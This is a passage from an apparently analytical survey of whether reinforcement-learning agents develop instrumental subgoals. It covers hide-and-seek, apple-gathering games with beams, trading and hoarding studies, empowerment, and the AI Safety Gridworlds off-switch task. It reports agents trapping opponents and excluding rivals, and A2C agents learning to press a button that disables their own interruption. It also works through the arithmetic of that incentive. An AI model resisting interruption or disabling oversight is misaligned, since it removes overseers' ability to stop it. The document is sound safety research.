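Another variant made each pellet vanish when a hider ate it and reappear elsewhere in the central square, so that only a fort around the whole square would secure the supply. The hiders learned to build such a fort after 15 billion samples of experience when the square was one-sixth as wide as the game area, and after 45 billion when it was one-fifth as wide. When it was one-quarter as wide, they ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves. This last result does not rule out a drive to secure resources, although an agent with such a drive might have been expected to try for some of the food. The larger fort may have been too hard to discover, and a small fort already earned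 the reward for hiding.

The most striking result came from the food-protection game, which has no reward for hiding. In this game, 50 pellets are scattered across a large central square. Whenever either of the two seekers collects a pellet, both gain 3 points and the three hiders lose as much. The hiders have seven elongated boxes and a preparation phase of 100 steps, out of 200, in which the seekers can't move. During the last 60 steps the hiders can't move either. Baker and colleagues hoped to see the hiders build a large, complicated fort around the food.

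After about 70 billion samples, the hiders had instead learned to trap the seekers. During the preparation phase, they found the immobile seekers, pushed them into a corner of the room and walled them in with boxes, often using two to make sure the seekers could not get out. While two hiders pushed, the third followed at a distance and then fetched a box, without blocking its teammates' way out.

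Here, agents rewarded only for food physically disable their opponents. The trap resembles the dead-end corridor in Harris and simonsdsuo's maze, except that these hiders found it by trial and error. Yet nearly every part of the design favours it. The seekers cannot resist for half the episode, the simulator lets one agent shove another, and the hiders need a solution that will hold for 60 steps without them. Enclosing the food would have required a barrier around a square two-thirds as wide as the room, whereas two boxes can close off a corner. Trapping the seekers was easier, and the scoring did not penalise it.

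Hiders still learned the trap after some changes to the rules. In the standard version, hiders lost 1 point for going too near the walls after the preparation phase. Without this penalty, they learned the trap in half the time, and one of them stayed inside it with the seekers. When the penalty applied from the start, learning took twice as long, and the hiders kept to the middle of the room and used a long box to push the seekers away. The three teams were trained separately but reached the same final position. None of these versions let the seekers move from the beginning. That change would be the best test of whether hiders would still try to confine an opponent who could fight back.

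### Curiosity, transfer and the five tests

Hide-and-seek easily passes the check on rewards. Agents score no points for using boxes, ramps or locks, and the hiders do most of their work in a phase when nobody can score. The results of the other tests are less clear.

The food variants are only a partial test with different final goals, because in each of them one team still gains from hindering the other. A comparison with curiosity-driven agents goes further by removing the hiding and seeking. Baker and colleagues put agents among the same kinds of objects and rewarded each agent for reaching situations it had rarely been in. The bonus was 0.1 divided by the square root of the number of earlier visits. The agents moved boxes a great deal when the count covered only the boxes' positions, but much less when it also covered their rotation and velocity, or everything that a team of agents could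 observe. Another method, which rewards an agent for observations that a second network predicts badly, did slightly better than counting in the most complex setting.

OpenAI described these agents' use of the boxes as seemingly undirected, in contrast to the building of shelters. The experiment was meant to compare ways of exploring, but it also bears on instrumental convergence, because agents with the same objects and a different final goal did not develop comparable control over them. An obvious reason is that a curious agent has nobody to hide from, and a box that it has locked in place stops producing new situations. The use of locks in hide-and-seek therefore seems to depend more on having an opponent than on any general value in controlling objects.

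Baker and colleagues tested trained agents in new situations, without further training, by putting them in rooms with four to six hiders, three or four ramps, or more boxes than the usual maximum of nine. The hiders' reward declined only gradually, so what they had learned did not depend on there being exactly two ramps. This was a mild test, though, because the types of object, the opponents and the scoring stayed the same.

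The harder form was a set of five single-agent tasks with new rewards. Each agent kept most of its network, received a fresh final layer and went on training, and the comparison was with agents trained from scratch or first trained on curiosity:

- In Lock and Return, the agent has to find a box in a set of rooms, lock it and go back to where it started.
- In Sequential Lock, it has to lock four boxes in an order it must discover, using ramps to get between rooms.
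- In Construction from Blueprint, it has to place boxes on marked sites.
- In Shelter Construction, it has to surround a cylinder with boxes.
- In Object Counting, it watches boxes disappear behind walls to the left and right and has to predict how many went each way.

Hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both comparison groups on the first three tasks. They did slightly worse than the curiosity-trained agents on Object Counting. On Shelter Construction, they ended up no better than agents trained from scratch and learned a little more slowly.

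This failure is surprising because the agents' main accomplishment was building shelters. Networks from the running-and-chasing stage, before any tool use, did about as well on the construction tasks as networks from later stages. OpenAI concluded that the agents had a latent skill at moving objects precisely but could not use it in other contexts with only a little training.

A general drive towards control would have to carry over to new tasks, and these results show no sign of one, but the evidence is indirect. The five tasks tested what agents could do under a new reward, and an agent might keep a tendency to lock things up even if it is bad at building around a cylinder. Training on the new reward could also have removed that tendency before anyone looked for it. A more direct test would put trained hiders, with no further training, in a room where they can see that locking is pointless,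 for example because there are no seekers. A small penalty for locking would also help. Baker and colleagues report no such test, so their results don't show whether hiders lock ramps to keep seekers out or simply lock any ramp they find.

The researchers came closest to looking inside the network with Object Counting, a test in which they froze the policy and trained a small classifier to read the count from the agent's memory. Networks from the first stage did extremely well, but networks from later stages lost the ability. The test concerns memory of where boxes went, so it doesn't show whether the network represents a closed fort or an out-of-reach ramp as a goal.

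Locking ramps is therefore clearly instrumental behaviour. It may well be a subgoal, since agents kept seekers from using the ramp in several ways across several games, but there is no test of whether they still do this when it no longer helps them. There is almost no evidence for an instrumental drive.

### Later versions of the game

Ten years ago, most laboratories could not have run an experiment on this scale, but simulators have since become much faster. Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023), in *An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation*, rebuilt the game on Madrona, a simulator that runs thousands of rooms at once on a graphics processor. Their version ran 1.9 million steps a second, about 270 times as fast as the original code. From that speed, they estimated that the whole sequence of stages, which needs 115 billion steps (roughly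 480 million episodes), would take a day and a half on a single processor, and that forts and ramp use would appear within four hours. They did not report retraining the agents through the stages.

The quadrant game in the work on subgame curriculum learning comes closest to repeating the hide-and-seek results. Its agents progressed through running and chasing, fort-building, ramp use and ramp defence, but box surfing and the defence against it do not appear there.

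*Replication of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (2023) is harder to interpret. It let the agents fly, which made ramps pointless, and reproduced only chasing and the blocking of doors and windows. The designers rewarded hiders for closing an opening and trained them through four levels of increasing difficulty, so the results are evidence about shaped rewards. Without the levels, the hiders had learned only to run away after 3.3 million steps. The paper also mixes units when it presents its shelters as much quicker than OpenAI's, at 2.3 million steps against 25 million. OpenAI's figure counts episodes of 240 steps each, or about 6 billion steps in total.

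A designed curriculum can also replace some of what agents learn from opponents. *Variational Automatic Curriculum Learning for Sparse-Reward Cooperative Multi-Agent Problems* (2021) tested ramp use without competition, rewarding a single seeker for getting into a closed room where a hider stayed still. After 25 million steps, success rates under five training methods ranged from 6.4% to 99.7%. The original seekers took around 100 million episodes to begin using ramps, in a more complicated room. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* used the same task and favoured easy starting positions, with the ramp right beside the wall and the agent beside the ramp. Seekers can therefore learn to use ramps without an improving rival, provided there is a reward behind the wall and they have either a great deal of experience or a well-ordered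 curriculum.

The most recent version uses a pretrained model instead of learning from scratch. In *AgentGarten* (2026), a technical report from the laboratory MirroS, one hider prepares the scene and then hands over to one seeker. Both see only first-person images, act by writing short Python programs and write lessons in "playbooks" after every round of five games. Hiders were building shelters from panels by round 4, and seekers were using a ramp to cross walls by round 10, within 50 games. In one game a seeker jumped from the ramp, fell short, moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again, as one would expect of an agent with a subgoal.

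However, a model trained on text and images from the web has already learned what ramps and barricades are for. *AgentGarten* notes this and warns against reading the figures as a ratio of learning efficiency. Its agents had to work out how to apply that knowledge with the controls they had. The 2019 agents started without it, so their forts are better evidence that reward and competition alone can produce the step.

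### Physical robots

No one appears to have trained physical robots to play hide-and-seek with boxes and locks. In three recent cases, robots learned to compete in simulation and then applied those skills on real hardware. In two of these cases, the robots obstructed their rivals.

The most minor example comes from robot soccer. In *Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams* (2025), a four-legged robot learned within three rounds of training to bounce the ball off a wall and into the goal, and the defending robot learned to move early to intercept the rebound. The attacker used the wall as a tool and the defender had to adapt, as happened with the ramps in hide-and-seek.

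*Cooperative-Competitive Team Play of Real-World Craft Robots* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes behaviour closer to resource denial. Two teams of wheeled robots each try to build a two-storey structure from blocks and folding ramps, but there is one block too few for both to finish. The team that completes its structure wins. Some robots learned to enter the other team's area and raise a block there so that the opponents could not build. The physical robots also showed this blocking behaviour. A robot also learned to take a block from the opponents' structure and use it to complete its own team's.

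The missing block explains much of the blocking and stealing. Zhao and colleagues left it out to make the game zero-sum, so taking a block from the opponents both helps one team and sets the other back. They guided the learning by forbidding actions they judged unhelpful, so the robots had to learn strategy but not how to back into a ramp. They describe blocking and stealing in individual games but do not say how often either happened. They also do not report the obvious ablation, a version with enough blocks for both teams. If the robots still obstructed their opponents when both teams could finish, scarcity would not explain it.

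Drone racing allows a comparison that hide-and-seek lacks, in which the rival drops out. Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, trained pairs of 32-gram drones to race through gates. A drone earned 10 points for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing one from behind and 50 for finishing a lap first, with small deductions for hard turning and crashing. It earned nothing for speed itself or for blocking its opponent. In a real race, a drone with a narrow lead flew wide into a gate and forced its opponent outwards into the frame.

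The drones could observe each other's position and velocity, so a drone could in principle tell when its opponent was out of the race. On the more complex track, its average speed was 5.9 metres per second against an active opponent and 5.3 after the opponent had crashed. The difference was larger at the final gate, 8.3 against 5.4. After the crash, the drone would still get the gate and lap rewards as long as it stayed in the air, so it had less to gain by taking risks. Fast, aggressive flight was at least partly a means of staying ahead. Opponents presumably crashed during training too, so the drone may have learned a separate habit for that situation without reasoning about the risks.

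Pasumarti and colleagues also raced their competition-trained drones against opponents trained by other methods. Their drones won 91% of simulated races on average. On real hardware, one opponent flew so erratically that the competition-trained drone crashed in all three races against it, twice while clearly in the lead.

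## Gathering, excluding and hoarding in resource games and open-ended worlds

The hiders and the racing drones gained when their opponents did badly because their designers had set one side's score against the other's. Bostrom's prediction about resources is also meant to cover agents whose only conflict is that they could all use the same resources. The games closest to that situation give each agent its own score, usually for food, and let it learn how to deal with the others.

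Gathering means collecting a resource, exclusion means keeping others away from it, and hoarding means keeping more of it than the agent can use before the episode ends. In many of these games, collecting the resource earns the reward, so gathering is the final goal and only exclusion can be instrumental. Other games reward a later outcome, such as staying alive, so gathering can be instrumental too.

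### Apples and a beam

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained pairs of agents on a gridworld game called Gathering. Players earn 1 point for each apple they collect, and apples grow back after a fixed delay. A player can also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove the other player for a set number of steps. A hit doesn't change either player's score, so the only benefit of firing is time to collect apples without competition.

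The agents learned with DQN, using small networks with two hidden layers of 32 units. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps, and training lasted 40 million steps. Leibo and colleagues varied how long apples took to grow back and how long a removed player stayed out. Agents fired more often when apples grew back slowly and when a hit kept the rival out for longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When further training changed the firing rate, it nearly always increased it.

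This is what one would expect if the beam is a means of getting apples. An agent that stops to aim loses time for picking apples but gains the rival's share while the rival is away. If apples grow back faster than one agent can pick them, the rival's share doesn't increase the number it can collect. In the settings where apples were most plentiful, even patient agents did not learn to attack.

The effect of scarcity is probably the more reliable of the two findings. Leibo and colleagues divided the number of shots by the time both players were in the game. If they included shots that an agent fired while its rival was out, longer removals would raise this rate even if the agent's policy stayed the same.

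Leibo and colleagues also varied the agents. Those that discounted the future less fired more, presumably because the benefit of removing a rival arrives later. Agents that learned from a larger store of past experience fired less, which they attribute to extra experience helping an agent more with evading the beam than with aiming it. Agents with larger networks fired more. Hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than walking to apples, so a small network may never learn to do it.

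Leibo and colleagues ran the same comparison on a second game, Wolfpack, in which two wolves chase a prey and both score more if they are close together at the capture. Larger networks made these agents more cooperative, because hunting together was the harder skill. In both games, extra capacity brought out whichever useful behaviour was harder to learn, so more capable agents are not always more aggressive.

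### A stock that can run out

Nothing the players do in Gathering affects how fast the apples return. That is still true of the version in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), where apples grow back on a 25-step timer. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, made regrowth depend on what the players leave behind. The chance that an apple grows back on an empty spot depends on how many apples remain within two squares of it:

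| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 |
| More than 4 | 0.1 |

A patch that agents pick bare therefore stays bare until the next episode. Twelve agents share the map, and each has a beam that removes any agent it hits from the map for 25 steps. A hit again transfers no points between agents.

A single agent on a small map learned to leave enough apples for the patch to recover, but twelve agents together did not at first. Over roughly the first 900 episodes, they got better at finding apples and almost stopped using the beam, which had brought them no benefit. By then they were picking so efficiently that they stripped the map about halfway through each episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as at the start of training, when they moved at random.

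From around episode 1,500, agents learned to remove rivals beside the last few apples so they could take those apples themselves. They later fired the beam when apples were less scarce, and then when there were plenty. The total harvest recovered and ended slightly above its original level, because some of the twelve agents were out of the game at any moment. No agent was rewarded for conserving the stock. Perolat and colleagues also trained agents without the beam, and these often used up the apples before the episode ended.

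After 3,000 episodes, a policy that used the beam earned more reward than one that didn't, regardless of how many other agents were firing. The group earned the most reward when seven of its members did not fire.

Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of the twelve agents to find out whether it would hold territory. This agent kept to a smaller part of the map than the others, drove them out of it and collected more apples than they did. Its patch stayed productive while the other eleven stripped the rest of the map.

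They then gave everyone the beam again and changed the walls. Four maps each had four regions:

- On a map where each region was a room with a single entrance, the first agent to learn to keep others out took most of the reward for a long time, although the rest eventually caught up.
- On a similar map where apples grew faster in one corner, the rest never caught up.
- On a map with two additional entrances to each room, learning first gave no such advantage.
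- On a map without the interior walls, it gave none either.

Agents therefore excluded others where this was easy and useful, and did so less where borders were hard to defend. An instrumental subgoal would follow that pattern. However, Perolat and colleagues trained new agents for each map, so they did not test whether an agent would stop guarding its room once guarding no longer increased its reward. A simple test would be to take an agent that has learned to guard and place it on the map by itself, with its beam still working.

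The designers contributed a good deal here as well. In hide-and-seek they supplied locks, and in these games they supplied a weapon that takes only time to use, hits anyone in its path and has no effect except to remove a competitor. By the time of *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021), whose apple game has an unrewarded beam that removes players for 50 steps, reducing the size of the group had become a recognised use of the beam. Agents did have to learn when to fire it, but it is hard to see what else they could have learned to do with it.

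### Foraging to stay alive

In the apple games, agents are rewarded for collecting the resource itself. Suarez, Du and colleagues (2019) built *Neural MMO*, a world in the style of an online role-playing game, and ran experiments with up to 128 agents. Each agent earned 1 point for every step it stayed alive, but none for collecting food or water.

An agent starts with 32 units of food and 32 of water and uses one of each per step. Once either runs out, the agent loses one of its 10 health points per step, or two if both have run out. An agent that never ate or drank would therefore die after about 37 steps. Walking onto a forest tile gives 5 units of food and uses up the tile, which then has a 2.5% chance per step of growing back. Water is unlimited.

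Foraging in this world is clearly instrumental. It also illustrates convergence almost perfectly, since Suarez and colleagues made health depend on food, so an agent with almost any goal that takes more than 37 steps would have to forage. But the agents' efforts to survive are not evidence of an unrewarded tendency to survive, because they were rewarded only for surviving.

As Suarez and colleagues increased the number of agents on a fixed map, the agents spread out and covered more of it. When several populations with separate networks shared a world, each tended to settle in its own region. The agents mostly moved to places with enough food and fewer competitors, although they could have tried to drive others off the best land. Avoiding others seems to have been easier than excluding them on a large map where any agent could enter any area.

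Agents can fight, and each point of damage moves one unit of food and one of water from the victim to the attacker. Suarez and colleagues describe this transfer as an incentive to fight. A close-range blow does 10 points of damage, enough to kill a healthy agent at once. The researchers made this attack too strong on purpose, to test whether agents would learn to keep their distance, and the agents did. Robbing neighbours is another way to get food and water in this world, so an agent needs no general interest in weakening rivals to do it.

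*Neural MMO v1.3* (2020), a later description of the game, presents skilled fighters as securing rich regions for themselves. This describes what the combat rules allow. Evidence of exclusion would require a count of which agents entered each region and which were driven out.

### Producing and trading

Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, separate collecting from reward further in a game called Fruit Market. Ten agents pick apples and bananas, carry them and trade them over 1,000 steps, but score only by eating. Five are "Apple Farmers", which pick a ripe apple tree immediately but have only a 5% chance per step of picking a banana tree. They earn 1 point for eating an apple and 8 for eating a banana. The other five, "Banana Farmers", have these numbers reversed.

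An Apple Farmer does best if it picks apples, which it has little use for, and swaps them for bananas, which it likes. The agents learned to do this, with Apple Farmers picking mostly apples and eating mostly bananas, and Banana Farmers doing the reverse.

Johanson and colleagues built a map with an apple-rich region, a banana-rich region and a neutral region between them, separated by walls. When they reduced the density of trees in the neutral region to a quarter of the usual level, half of the agents there became merchants. These agents traded the fruit they were good at picking, buying it on the side where it was cheap and selling it on the side where it was expensive.

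Typical exchange rates show why this was profitable. One banana usually bought three apples on the apple side, and two apples bought three bananas on the banana side. An Apple Farmer could therefore turn one banana into four and a half, giving up 8 points now for 36 later, minus the points lost to walking. Among the Apple Farmers, merchants earned 22% more than those who sold only what they picked or traded less. Among the Banana Farmers, the difference was 32%.

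This is one of the clearer examples of an instrumental subgoal in these games. The merchants gave up immediate reward for goods that were valuable mainly in later trades. The behaviour also depended on how useful it was. No merchants appeared when trees were at half the usual density or more, since agents could pick enough to sell. At a tenth of the usual density, three of the four agents in each role became merchants. None did when the walls were removed, although prices still differed between regions at a tenth of the usual density. Johanson and colleagues could not tell whether trading between regions would have been profitable on the open map.

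As in the other games, the design made trading much easier to learn. An agent trades by posting an offer such as "two apples for one banana". The game swaps the goods automatically when two agents within four squares of each other have compatible offers, and theft is impossible. When Johanson and colleagues replaced the offers with simple actions for dropping fruit or giving it away, the agents tried these a little and then stopped using them.

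In *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Garbus and Pollack (2023) did get agents to trade by putting food down and picking it up. Their game penalises agents for being in the dark, so four agents spend every night around a campfire with little else to do. After about 55,000 rounds of training, they began to swap food there. Collecting fresh food earns points directly, so the game can't show whether agents gather without a reward, but it is more useful on exclusion. The agents have no beam or other way to fight or punish each other, and they did not fence off their food. They learned to avoid being cheated by a trading partner but not always by a third agent. Garbus and Pollack liken some of what they saw to tolerated theft, in which an animal with plenty lets others take some because defending it isn't worth the effort.

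### Is anyone hoarding?

None of these studies measured hoarding, in the sense of stock that an agent could not use before the episode ended. Fruit Market comes closest, because Johanson and colleagues published how much fruit agents picked, bought, ate and sold. Subtracting what went out from what came in gives roughly what was left. These are the averages per episode for agents in the neutral region:

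| Trees in the region | Agents | Fruit | Picked or bought | Eaten or sold | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual density | Apple Farmers | apples | 194.6 | 190.4 | 4.2 |
| Usual density | Apple Farmers | bananas | 235.8 | 234.8 | 1.0 |
| Usual density | Banana Farmers | apples | 254.7 | 253.6 | 1.1 |
| Usual density | Banana Farmers | bananas | 197.1 | 193.6 | 3.5 |
| One tenth | Apple Farmers | apples | 60.6 | 57.5 | 3.1 |
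| One tenth | Apple Farmers | bananas | 143.8 | 141.6 | 2.2 |
| One tenth | Banana Farmers | apples | 127.7 | 126.0 | 1.7 |
| One tenth | Banana Farmers | bananas | 48.5 | 46.0 | 2.5 |

Scarcity did not lead agents to stockpile fruit. They finished with between one and about four pieces of each fruit, whether they had handled 50 or 250, which looks like ordinary stock left over from trading.

Fruit Market discourages hoarding. An agent loses 0.25 points for each square it walks and 1 point for each step in water, so gathering fruit that it never eats or sells slightly lowers its score, and training should remove the behavior. A fairer test would let agents collect and store goods without penalty. Johanson and colleagues did train some agents with no penalty for movement, but they did so to study how prices affect supply.

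A further experiment with the same game shows that a penalty for hunger made agents keep a reserve. Each agent has a hunger level that starts at 30, falls by one per step and returns to 30 when the agent eats anything. While the level is at zero, the agent loses a point per step. With this penalty, agents carried some spare fruit of the kind they were good at picking. When Johanson and colleagues removed the penalty, agents carried less than one piece of each fruit on average, and there was almost no trade.

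Part of the explanation is that an agent that eats everything at once has nothing left to trade, so it never finds out that trade is possible. Agents without the penalty also spent their time slowly picking the fruit they liked, so they had little that anyone else wanted. To separate the two explanations, Johanson and colleagues removed the penalty and stopped each farmer from picking its preferred fruit. At first, these agents ate what they picked. They discovered trade later than agents with the penalty had, and began carrying more fruit around the time they discovered it.

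So the agents kept reserves when they had a use for them, as insurance against hunger or as something to trade, and kept almost none otherwise. This is fairly good evidence against a general tendency to accumulate, at least in agents of this kind. It also shows that a designer can greatly change agents' behavior with a penalty that they almost never incur once trained. Johanson and colleagues regard the hunger penalty as a form of reward shaping.

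In the later phase of training in the apple commons, apples remained on the map at the end of the episode, when leaving them could no longer benefit anyone. This is only an apparent counterexample, because the agents had no clock and saw just the squares around them. They could not tell the last step from any other, so leaving apples to regrow was still sensible as far as they could know.

*A computational approach to visual ecology with deep reinforcement learning* (2024) measured how much food simulated foragers wasted. Their fullness level could not go above 100, and any food beyond that was lost. Agents that received their own fullness as an input often stopped in front of food when nearly full and ate it later. They spent more than twice as much time standing still as agents without this input, and they lived longer. Some agents without the input had networks with memory and kept track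 of their fullness internally, but these wasted more food than agents with simpler networks. The foragers could not store anything, so this is a test of overeating rather than hoarding, but it does show agents leaving a resource alone until they could use it.

Later versions of Neural MMO would be better suited to the question, because their goods can pile up. In the contest described in *The NeurIPS 2022 Neural MMO Challenge* (2023), agents get gold and equipment mainly by defeating computer-controlled characters. The following year's contest had 128 agents and a global market. According to *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the organisers judged entrants by how many tasks their agents completed. That count does not show how much gold an agent still had when it died. This would be easy to record, and comparing it with what the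 agent could still have bought would measure hoarding directly. At present, the best-known candidates for hoarding are the agents that went on collecting surplus keys.

### Where designers paid for collecting

Much of the most impressive gathering comes from agents whose designers rewarded them for it. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft. It has 22 achievements, which include collecting materials, making tools, finding food and water and defeating monsters. An agent earns 1 point the first time it unlocks each achievement in an episode. Its reward also falls by 0.1 for every health point it loses and rises by 0.1 for every one it regains.

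Making a pickaxe in Crafter earns its own point, as rewarded captures do in chess, so it cannot count as an unrewarded subgoal, even if the agent also needs the pickaxe for mining.

A few steps remain unrewarded. Only the first piece of wood in an episode earns points, but an agent needs to keep gathering wood to progress, so the later pieces are a means to something else. Hafner also observed agents building tunnels, bridges and houses. A house earns no points as such, but it keeps out zombies, which appear in greater numbers at night. However, zombies take away health points, which count towards the score, and placing the materials can itself unlock achievements. Showing how much of the building was a means to later achievements would require a version without these health and placement rewards.

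DreamerV3, a learning system from 2023, became known for collecting diamonds in Minecraft without any human examples. Its designers gave it a point for each of twelve milestones, from the first log to the diamond. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team game Dota 2 in 2019, received small rewards for the gold and experience its heroes gained and a larger one for winning. Its designers also subtracted the other team's average reward from each hero's own, so preventing opponents from earning gold raised a hero's reward too. Neither its gathering nor its denial of resources is therefore evidence of unrewarded subgoals.

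These intermediate rewards were useful because an untrained agent would almost never reach a diamond by chance. Johanson and colleagues make the same point about trade, noting that reinforcement learning can make a rare behaviour common but cannot reward one that never happens. As a result, designers reward the intermediate steps in the games where a long unrewarded chain would be most informative. In Neural MMO, Gathering and Fruit Market, by contrast, an agent can find food by chance within a few steps.

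Imitation can replace these rewards, but it makes it harder to tell whether an agent discovered a subgoal or copied it. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, may have copied its mining from people. It first learned to imitate human players from nearly a million recorded games, and human players start mining in the opening seconds. In the reinforcement learning that followed, it was rewarded for victory and not for minerals, so its mining would pass the reward check. However, its designers also kept its behaviour close to what it had imitated, and sometimes gave it extra reward for building things in the same order as a human player.

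AlphaStar learned from human games, so its success doesn't show that a reward for winning would have produced mining in a program that had never seen anyone do it. OpenAI Five learned without human games, but it was rewarded for gold. In both cases, the designers had supplied the useful step before the outcome reward could produce it.

### Control as the reward

A designer can reward control directly to find out what means a world offers for reaching goals. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, using Crafter and three simulated physical tasks. Their agents earned reward for being in states with high empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence its future, and received no points for achievements.

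Ji and colleagues define the empowerment of a state s as

E(s) = max I(Z; S₊ | S₀ = s)

Z is a skill, meaning a whole way of behaving, that the agent picks at random. S₀ is the state in which the agent starts, and S₊ is a state it reaches later. I is mutual information, which here is how much the later state reveals about which skill the agent was using. The maximum is over the possible sets of skills. If an agent has eight equally likely skills that lead to eight different outcomes, I is 3 bits, because it takes three yes-or-no questions to pick out one of eight. If all eight lead to the same outcome, I is 0. Turner and colleagues had objected that older versions of empowerment depend on an arbitrary choice of how many steps ahead to consider. This version uses a discount factor instead, as POWER does.

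The agent alternates between two policies. In Crafter, the first runs for 100 steps and is trained to reach states with high empowerment, and the second then follows a randomly chosen skill for 900 steps. A separate network learns to predict the skill from the state where it began and a state it reached later, and the skills are rewarded for being easy to tell apart. A state's empowerment is estimated as the average value of eight random skills from that state, and this estimate is the first policy's reward.

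During the first phase, agents' estimated empowerment rose as they collected wood and saplings, built a crafting table and made tools. After the switch, the estimate fell as they used the materials to make more tools, mine and build. Ji and colleagues describe this as accruing power and then spending it. They report that agents consistently unlocked seven or eight of the 22 achievements, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method that explores without the game's rewards. In one training run, an agent built a kind of house out of plants and crafting tables.

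Agents stopped accumulating after 100 steps because the designers switched policies at that point, so the experiment doesn't show that agents decided they had enough. The highest achievement count, more than nine, came from a variant whose reward no longer estimated empowerment, while a variant that used the proper estimate from the beginning unlocked far fewer. Achievements are therefore only a loose guide to how much control an agent had.

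The designers also had to decide which things the agent's control would be measured over, and in Crafter they counted only its inventory. They left out health, hunger and thirst because an agent might otherwise gain "control" by learning skills such as lowering its own health. Since empowerment here means influence over the inventory, it is not very surprising that agents collect items.

Another task from Ji and colleagues shows how much this decision matters. A four-legged simulated "ant" shares a walled arena with a ball. When they counted control over all 42 variables describing the ant and the ball, the ant walked to the middle of the arena. This matches the maze calculations of Harris and simonsdsuo, in which far-sighted agents had the most POWER near the centre. When Ji and colleagues kept the same body and physics but counted only the ball's position, the ant walked to the ball, from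 where different skills kicked it in different directions.

These results support what Thorstad calls Goal Realization in a much larger world than the gridworlds. Crafter contains materials and tools that widen the range of things an agent can do next, and an agent must stay alive to do any of them. But the results are not evidence for or against Goal Pursuit. Control was the final goal here, so the experiment cannot show whether agents rewarded for something else would come to seek control as a means.

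Ji and colleagues compare their agents with ones that earn a point for every step they stay alive, the same reward as in Neural MMO. The agents rewarded for survival learned survival skills but not the more complex crafting, although the same materials were available. Better tools may have done little to prolong their lives, or the agents may never have discovered that the tools would help.

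## Gridworlds with an off-switch

An agent that earns a point for every step it survives has survival as its final goal. To test whether an agent will learn to stay switched on as a means to another goal, a designer has to reward something other than survival and add a switch that can stop the agent before it earns that reward. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) does this in a gridworld small enough to work out by hand.

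### The task and its arithmetic

The agent has to walk through a warehouse to a goal cell, which gives 50 points and ends the episode. The agent loses 1 point per step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. The way to the goal leads through a narrow corridor, where one tile has a 50% chance of halting the agent. A halted agent stays on the tile until the episode runs out and keeps losing a point per step. Stepping on a button elsewhere in the warehouse disables the halt but earns no points.

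Leike and colleagues want an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruption, so it should ignore the button. They measure this with a second score, hidden from the agent, that equals the ordinary reward in episodes without an interruption.

Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, who gave the same grid to language models, counts 8 steps for the direct route and 12 for the detour by the button. The returns are therefore 42 and 38, and the detour is 4 points worse on the hidden score. But a halted episode costs 100 points, so the direct route averages

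0.5 × 42 + 0.5 × (−100) = −29

while the detour always brings 38.

If the tile halts the agent with probability p, the direct route scores 42 − 142p on average. Pressing the button, which scores 38, is better once p exceeds 4/142, or about 2.8%. If a halted episode scored 0 instead of −100, the direct route would average 42(1 − p), and the threshold would be about 9.5%. These figures are undiscounted. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Leike and colleagues' agents used, the 2.8% threshold rises to about 5.4%.

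The designer therefore sets the size of the incentive to disable the switch. With a 50% chance of being halted, moving the button until the detour took more than 71 extra steps would also remove the incentive. A designer can even reverse it. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an optimal agent that heads for shutdown because its rewards are negative everywhere else.

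### What the trained agents did

Leike and colleagues trained agents on the grid with two algorithms, A2C and Rainbow. A2C adjusts a policy using the actions the agent has just taken. Rainbow, a successor to DQN, estimates the value of each action and can learn from stored experience. The researchers ran each algorithm 20 times, for a million steps per run. They dropped the worst quarter of the runs, mainly because A2C was unstable, so their results do not show how often A2C failed to learn the task.

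A2C learned to press the button, and Rainbow ignored the interruptions. Rainbow's result depended on which action was recorded. On the halting tile, the agent would choose "left", towards the goal, but the halt replaced this with "up", which kept it in place. Leike and colleagues had to change their program slightly so that Rainbow learned from the "up" it took and not the "left" it had chosen.

### Why some algorithms ignore the halt

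Orseau and Armstrong (2016) had predicted this result in theory a year earlier, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*. In their example, a robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or go out and carry boxes in for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, a person shuts it down and carries it in, for a reward of 0. The designers wanted the robot to prefer carrying boxes in, but if it treats the interruptions as part of the job, it has more reason to stay indoors.

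Orseau and Armstrong propose that an interruption should temporarily replace the agent's policy without changing its task. They call an agent safely interruptible if, even after many interruptions, it learns to act as though it will never be interrupted again. Whether an agent does so depends on its learning algorithm.

Q-learning and Sarsa both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s. After each step, they move this estimate towards a target:

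Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward just received and s′ is the next state. Q-learning uses the maximum value over all actions available in s′, while Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent takes there.

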